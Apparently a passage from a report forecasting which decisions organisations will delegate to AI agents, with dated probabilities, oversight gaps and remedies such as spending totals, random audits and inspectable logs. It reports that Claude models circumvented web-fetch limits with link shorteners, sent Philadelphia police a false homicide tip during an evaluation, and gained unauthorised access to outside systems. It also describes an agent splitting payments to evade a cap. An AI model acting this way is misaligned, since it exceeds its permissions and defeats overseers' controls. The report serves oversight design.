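Competition could change the order where speed wins customers or staff. At PSG, the recruitment company that tested AI interviews, recruiters took longer to make offers when the AI had done the interview. An employer that keeps losing good applicants to faster rivals might delegate offers to an agent earlier than the table predicts. But four of the five most common uses of AI in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey were back-office functions that customers rarely see, and the Dutch government automated student grants and speeding fines though it had no competitors.

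Finally, a scandal can change the order by leading an organisation to take a decision back from software, as happened after Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In the table, a scandal lowers the blame and acceptance scores of one decision, and may lower its legal score if lawmakers respond. It rarely affects unrelated decisions; for example, Michigan's mistakes with unemployment fraud didn't lead companies to rethink how they pay invoices.

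Firms can become less willing to delegate even without a scandal. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two VentureBeat surveys of organisations with autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% allowed some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. The figure fell to 56% in August. Part of the fall may reflect who answered, but it is a reason not to assume that delegation only increases.

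### What very fast progress would change

Two articles published on 10 November 2026 give very different impressions of how soon this will happen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. This develops Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that high-stakes uses can lag decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

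The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Surveys of firms mostly support Kapoor and colleagues on the pace so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In US Census Bureau data from late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment over six months (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026).

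Internal controls are one likely cause of delay. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that 75% of executives surveyed by IBM had seen governance, risk or compliance delay AI-driven action. IBM sells products to manage these problems, so it has an interest in the result.

But these surveys cover firms using earlier and weaker AI, and use is rising. By October 2026, 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the previous two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The effects have been slow so far, but they could be fast once an agent can do nearly all of an employee's job.

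The AI Futures Project's record suggests that forecasts of AI progress can be too fast or too slow. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by more than their scenario had predicted for that date. Under their most aggressive model three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance of happening.

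If AI became so good at judgement that every decision scored 2 for codifiability, small purchases would tie with invoices, but the order for firms would otherwise stay the same. In government, small purchases would overtake speeding fines. The score for stopping a benefit would rise only from 3 to 4, because better judgement doesn't remove the claimant's objections or change the law.

If agents also made so few mistakes that every error score below 2 rose by one point, job offers would score the same as rejections, and the gap between the first and last decisions firms delegate would shrink from eight points to five. Very fast progress would therefore bring the dates closer together much more than it would change the order, and an organisation might delegate in three years what would otherwise have taken fifteen.

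Over time, better agents could also change the other scores. If everyone knew that an agent made fewer mistakes than a manager, the manager might face more blame for overruling it than for following it. New firms could avoid slow organisational change by building their work around agents from the start. Laws would probably change more slowly, so governments could fall further behind firms.

Fast progress could also make delegation more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align such powerful AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the aims they intend. If capable agents worked against their owners, even a small permission could lead to a large loss. Many decisions would then score lower because errors in them could do more damage, and organisations that noticed in time would take back authority.

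### Dated forecasts

Published forecasts mostly predict how many organisations will use AI, and we can infer little from them about what authority those organisations will give it. The Star reports that the research firm Gartner expected 40% of financial services firms to be using AI agents by the end of 2026. This now looks too low, since the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found 52% of financial firms adopting them, including pilots, and the Bank of England's survey found 80%. But firms that answer such surveys may be keener on AI than others, and only 2% of those in the Bank's survey had broadly autonomous agents.

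Small differences in wording can produce very different figures. CIO Dive cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy. That figure could include firms whose agents only draft emails without asking. IDC, a research firm, predicts that 60% of the world's 2,000 largest companies will run most of their business processes "AI-first" by 2029 (Gibson (2026), in *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029*). This prediction would be hard to disprove without a precise definition of "AI-first".

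The forecasts below use the test for delegated authority. The probabilities are this report's own estimates. "Large employer" means one with at least 10,000 staff, and "government" means a national or state government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Forecast | Deadline (end of year) | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms let agents make small purchases | 2027 | 85% | Five of the 500 largest American companies publicly confirm it |
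| British financial firms delegate a sensitive activity | 2028 | 55% | A Bank of England survey finds at least 20% of firms using agents to make trades, payments or customer decisions without case-by-case approval |
| A large employer lets an agent reject applicants unseen | 2028 | 85% | The employer confirms it, or a court or regulator finds it |
| A US federal agency lets an agent make small purchases | 2028 | 40% | A published agency policy or audit confirms it |
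| A government withdraws AI from a benefits, tax or enforcement decision after wrongful decisions | 2028 | 85% | An official announcement or court order |
| A large employer lets an agent make job offers | 2029 | 55% | The employer confirms it, or a court or regulator finds it |
| A government lets an agent that reads written evidence grant benefits | 2029 | 65% | A law, official policy or audit confirms it |
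| A government lets such an agent stop benefits | 2030 | 20% | A law, official policy or audit confirms it |
| A large employer lets an agent dismiss employees, not contractors | 2030 | 15% | The employer confirms it, or a court or regulator finds it |
| A police force lets an agent order arrests | 2030 | 2% | A law, official policy or court record confirms it |

The financial forecast is among the least certain. It depends on the Bank running another detailed survey by 2028, which it will probably do, since it ran surveys in 2022, 2024 and 2026. New rules could move the result either way. The FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Clear rules on who pays for mistakes might encourage banks to delegate, while strict personal liability for managers would discourage them.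 *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, says "we don't know how far this goes".

Two comparisons test the predicted order more directly than any single date. There is about a 90% chance that the first confirmed case of a large employer letting an agent reject job applicants will come before the first confirmed case of one letting an agent make job offers. There is a similar chance that a government will let an agent grant benefits on written evidence before it lets one stop them. If both predictions failed, the scoring method would need replacing even if most of the dates were right.

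The probabilities also depend on how fast AI improves. The dismissal forecast is based on a 25% chance that AI able to do nearly all office work will arrive by the end of 2028. If it does, the chance that a large employer delegates dismissals by 2030 is perhaps 30%, and if it doesn't, perhaps 10%. The combined probability is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for the chance of such AI arriving before 2028 is 50%. Using that instead of 25% raises the result only to 20%.

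## Where oversight will fall behind

The decisions organisations delegate first are mostly small, numerous and easy for them to reverse, and few people complain about them. Managers therefore have little reason to check the results. A manager who expects a mistake to cost $20 and cause no trouble is unlikely to pay someone to look for it. So oversight gaps should tend to appear where organisations delegate earliest.

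Oversight is less likely to fall behind for invoice matching and speeding fines, because the company or the driver has a reason to look for mistakes. The argument that it will fall behind is much stronger for decisions whose mistakes mainly harm people who never hear of them, such as leaving a job application unread. Oversight can also fail in serious cases that a person still formally decides, if an agent has prepared the case or several companies share responsibility for the agent.

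### Small actions that add up

Suppose a company lets a marketing agent spend up to $500 at a time without approval. Over a few months the agent subscribes to 30 data services at $400 a month each. The company now pays $12,000 a month, although no single purchase reached the limit. A monthly cap on the agent's card would stop this, but a company with 40 agents, each with a cap of $5,000, could still lose $200,000 in a month.

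An agent may also learn to work around a limit on single actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in that report "persistence", meaning a model works around a restriction when it should stop. An agent that needs a $900 service but has a limit of $500 per payment might make two payments of $450.

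Many actions have no price to add up, so case-by-case approval can miss the pattern they form. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a hypothetical city that lets one AI system coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets. The system sends more patrols to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra officers record more incidents, so the system sends still more patrols. Meanwhile, investment moves towards neighbourhoods that already do well. No single decision is clearly wrong, so an official who approved them one at a time might never object.

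An incident in Philadelphia shows how long a small action can go unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic was testing its Claude Haiku 4.5 model by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder on a site where Philadelphia police collect tips. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

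On 7 October, Anthropic told Philadelphia police that Claude had submitted a false homicide tip to their unsolved murder website 81 days earlier (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)). The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

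The tip did little harm, and nobody had given the model any authority over police work. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. It was better placed than most organisations to notice the tip, because it had built the model, run the test and kept the records. A typical company that buys an agent would have less expertise and fewer records to search.

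### Triage that nobody can appeal

A city housing department might receive 2,000 repair requests a month, have enough inspectors for 300, and let an agent choose which homes they visit. One tenant writes a single line about damp, and the agent ranks her request 1,700th because other tenants gave more detail. She assumes the queue is long and doesn't appeal because she doesn't know there was a decision to appeal. The department therefore receives few complaints, which makes the agent look successful.

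A right to human review does little for many of the people a decision has harmed. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that this right puts the burden on them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to use it.

New York City has tried to make this kind of triage visible in hiring. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must have the software independently audited for bias each year, publish the results and tell candidates they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek civil penalties.

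In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found it "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

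The comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), helps explain the difference. The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, and job applicants often don't know that AI has screened them. The department therefore relied on information from the employers with the most reason to withhold it. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to do better.

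The audit is good evidence that a disclosure law can fail without active inspection. It is not evidence that the 17 cases involved discrimination, because an employer can break the law by failing to publish a document. An employer that publishes everything the law requires can still reject good applicants, since a bias audit compares groups and does not check whether the software judged each person correctly.

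The law applies only when software plays a predominant role in a decision, so an employer whose managers play that role is exempt (Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*). Like Article 22 of the GDPR, this exemption gives employers a reason to add a nominal human reviewer.

### A human signature on an agent's case

Imagine that a city official must decide whether to suspend a taxi driver's licence. An agent has read the records and drafted a one-page case based on two passengers' complaints, but has left out an email in which one of them withdrew the complaint. The official reads the page carefully, finds nothing wrong and signs. She could have caught the omission only by opening the original records, which she had no particular reason to do.

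Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Omission errors are especially likely when an agent selects the evidence a person sees.

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, while others stress that officials don't have to follow its advice. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines this precisely. Green argues that research doesn't show that any of these approaches is a reliable protection.

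People are often poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In one trial Green cites, London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations don't reliably help and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green adds that organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

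Green counts American judges' decisions to override recommendations to release defendants as harmful discretion, but whether the judges were wrong depends partly on how much one values preventing crime. Most of his evidence also concerns tools that produce a score or a match, whereas a person can question an AI agent in ordinary language.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, also want researchers to take officials' biases seriously, but in their experiments they found less automation bias than Green's argument might suggest. In three Dutch studies published in 2023, they showed people predictions about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed that a human expert had. The 605 participants in the first study were no more likely to follow the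 algorithm than the expert.

The second study, of 904 people, confirmed this result but also found what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A reviewer with this bias would correct an agent's mistakes about some people more often than its mistakes about others.

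The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair, then recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. The result is encouraging, but that alertness may fade. Participants in all three studies also saw the contradictory evidence, whereas the official with the taxi driver's case never did. And people who defer equally to a machine and an expert may still miss the mistakes of both.

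More recent experiments suggest that small changes to a reviewer's job matter a great deal. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because disagreeing took more work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so an organisation that chooses the staff most enthusiastic about AI to supervise agents may be choosing poor reviewers.

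Only 13.6% of the testers in the Claude Code experiment stopped a dangerous command, perhaps partly because approving it took almost no effort.

### When human review works

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide some of the best evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from software that estimates the risk to the child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied their decisions when a fault made the software display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

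These workers knew what the caller had reported and could look at other information about the family, so they did not depend on the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also cites research finding that time pressure and complex tasks may increase reliance on software, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces automation bias. Green notes that reviewers can do better when they make a preliminary judgement before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Employers can also prepare reviewers for particular mistakes. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), taking a test of unconscious associations before screening made people 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about status.

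The official in the taxi example would therefore do better with the original records, enough time to read them and no penalty for disagreeing with the agent. Providing these conditions would be too expensive for the millions of small decisions that organisations will delegate first.

Review also helps less as AI improves. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together performed worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do well when people were better than the AI at the task, and badly when the AI was better. An organisation therefore can't assume that adding a person makes a decision more accurate, although a reviewer may still know something a better agent doesn't, such as that a claimant was in hospital.

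An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors. Airport scanners already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags to test whether staff notice them. An agency could plant mistakes in one of every hundred prepared cases, then stop relying on reviewers who miss most of them. Leaving something out of a case, such as a letter, would also show whether reviewers open the original records.

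### Responsibility split between vendor and user

A bank might use a vendor's agent to check loan applications, and the agent might run on another developer's model. After the developer updates the model, the agent starts asking people with foreign addresses for extra documents, and many give up. The bank tested the agent before the update. The vendor monitors whether the software is running, but doesn't see who gets a loan. The developer tested the model on general tasks and doesn't know that a bank uses it this way. All three companies can show that they carried out their checks, but none of them checked how the update affected loan applicants.

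Split responsibility can also leave the nearest operator to take the blame for a system's failure, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies that produced the system blamed the people who used it. The city's police chief also blamed them, saying, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer.

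The investigation was poor, and the police could have checked the match. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and other leaders still let officers use it. Green argues that the people who choose such a system should be held accountable for it.

Litigation could give vendors more reason to care about errors in their tools, as the case against Workday shows. Fisher Phillips reports that proposed bills in New York State would let job applicants sue the companies that develop and sell hiring tools, as well as the employers that use them. Shared liability encourages all of them to look for errors. But an applicant still needs to know that software rejected her and why, so the bills would work badly without better records and disclosure.

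### Could small delegations erode human control?

Some researchers think that many small delegations could eventually threaten people's control over society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve human interests for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on human labour, which gives workers influence they may never consciously use. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour, for instance, has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy and satisfied.

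Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken people's influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human labour, companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. People would then earn a smaller share of income and have less influence as consumers. Companies that profit from the change could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make further delegation easier.

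Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and other resources until many people cannot meet their basic needs. They consider human extinction possible, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop disempowerment.

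If 500 clerks send out unlawful debt notices, some of them may object, resign or talk to a journalist. Replacing them with an AI agent saves their salaries but also removes this check. An organisation that considers one decision at a time can easily miss the loss. It gives up the check without deciding to, because the check was never anybody's job.

The main objection is that the argument depends on a long series of developments continuing in the same direction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming, openly or implicitly, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. AI has improved quickly so far, which makes the assumption reasonable in the short term, but it is much less certain over the decades that a complete loss of influence might take. Delays in one part of the economy could also give legislators time to respond.

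Another objection is that people could use reliable AI agents to protect their interests. Shareholders would still own companies, voters would still elect governments, and both could instruct agents to find and report harmful trends. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions is not enough, because competition can push all the designers towards outcomes that few of them want. This reply is strongest where a company would lose business by slowing down alone, and weaker where a government can impose the same limit on every company.

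Governments have also taken authority back from software, as they did after Robodebt and MiDAS, so losing control of a decision need not be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues would expect such reversals to get harder if companies that profit from AI gain political influence, and an agency that no longer employs caseworkers can't quickly return their work to people. Kulveit and colleagues' account of competitive pressure and weak oversight is plausible for individual organisations, but their conclusion about humanity as a whole is speculative.

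### Remedies for each gap

Limits on totals are the simplest remedy for small actions that add up. A company can limit what all its agents together spend with one supplier or in one month, which also makes splitting a purchase pointless. It can also limit actions that have no price. For example, a benefits agency could make its system pause once an agent has stopped 50 payments in a day, so that a fault affects dozens of families rather than thousands before someone looks. Santoro similarly recommends automatic pauses when results fall outside an expected range. But someone has to choose the right total, and a limit will miss an agent that harms one person a day.

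For triage, the best remedy is to review a random sample of cases the agent rejected or never selected. The Internal Revenue Service has long audited some tax returns at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it can use such audits to find dishonest returns that its models score as low-risk. An employer could do the same with unread job applications. If the agent wrongly passed over a share *q* of them, and a reviewer recognises a share *d* of those mistakes, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* applications is

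1 − (1 − *q* × *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table shows how many applications the reviewer must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

| Share wrongly passed over | Sample needed if the reviewer recognises half of mistakes | Sample needed if the reviewer recognises 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 219 |
| 2% | 299 | 1,100 |
| 0.5% | 1,197 | 4,404 |

At $5 per application, a sample of 299 would cost about $1,500, which a large employer could easily afford. Finding one mistake would show only that a problem exists, so the employer would need a larger sample to estimate its size or compare groups of applicants. Reviewers should see these applications mixed with ones the agent selected, and should not see the agent's scores. Employers have little reason of their own to pay for such audits, so regulators would probably have to require them.

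Notice and appeal work better for decisions that people can evaluate themselves, such as a fine or the loss of a benefit. They work less well for triage, because applicants can't judge whether a ranking was right just from being told that software produced it. New York's experience also suggests that some employers won't send a notice. Notices should give the main facts behind a decision and an easy way to correct them. The driver with the withdrawn complaint could then tell the city what the agent had left out.

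Cases that a person signs off on need a different check. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that its plan for human review works. The agency would publish its evidence and could go ahead only after public review and approval. This would expose many reviewers who oversee decisions in name only, and agencies could gather the evidence by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. But the process would be slow, and Green intends it for high-stakes decisions, so it would usually not cover small delegations.

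Logs that outsiders can inspect help most when several companies share responsibility, because an investigator can follow a decision from the model to the person it affected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. The company first searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August 2026, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found records that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January.

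Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, since no team of people could read that many. Inspecting logs on this scale therefore depends on another AI system, which may make mistakes. Logs also contain personal information, so an employer can't simply publish them, but it could give regulators and approved researchers access.

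Finally, each agent should have a named owner in the organisation that uses it. Otherwise an agent can keep running long after the employee who set it up left, or after a vendor changed the model. A public register of agents and their owners would help outsiders know whom to ask, but somebody has to check that it is complete. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

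The owner needs the power to stop the agent, change its targets and pay for audits. An owner with none of these powers can be blamed for what the agent does but can't control it. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to give the overseers of high-risk systems suitable authority, but this requirement won't cover most small delegations.
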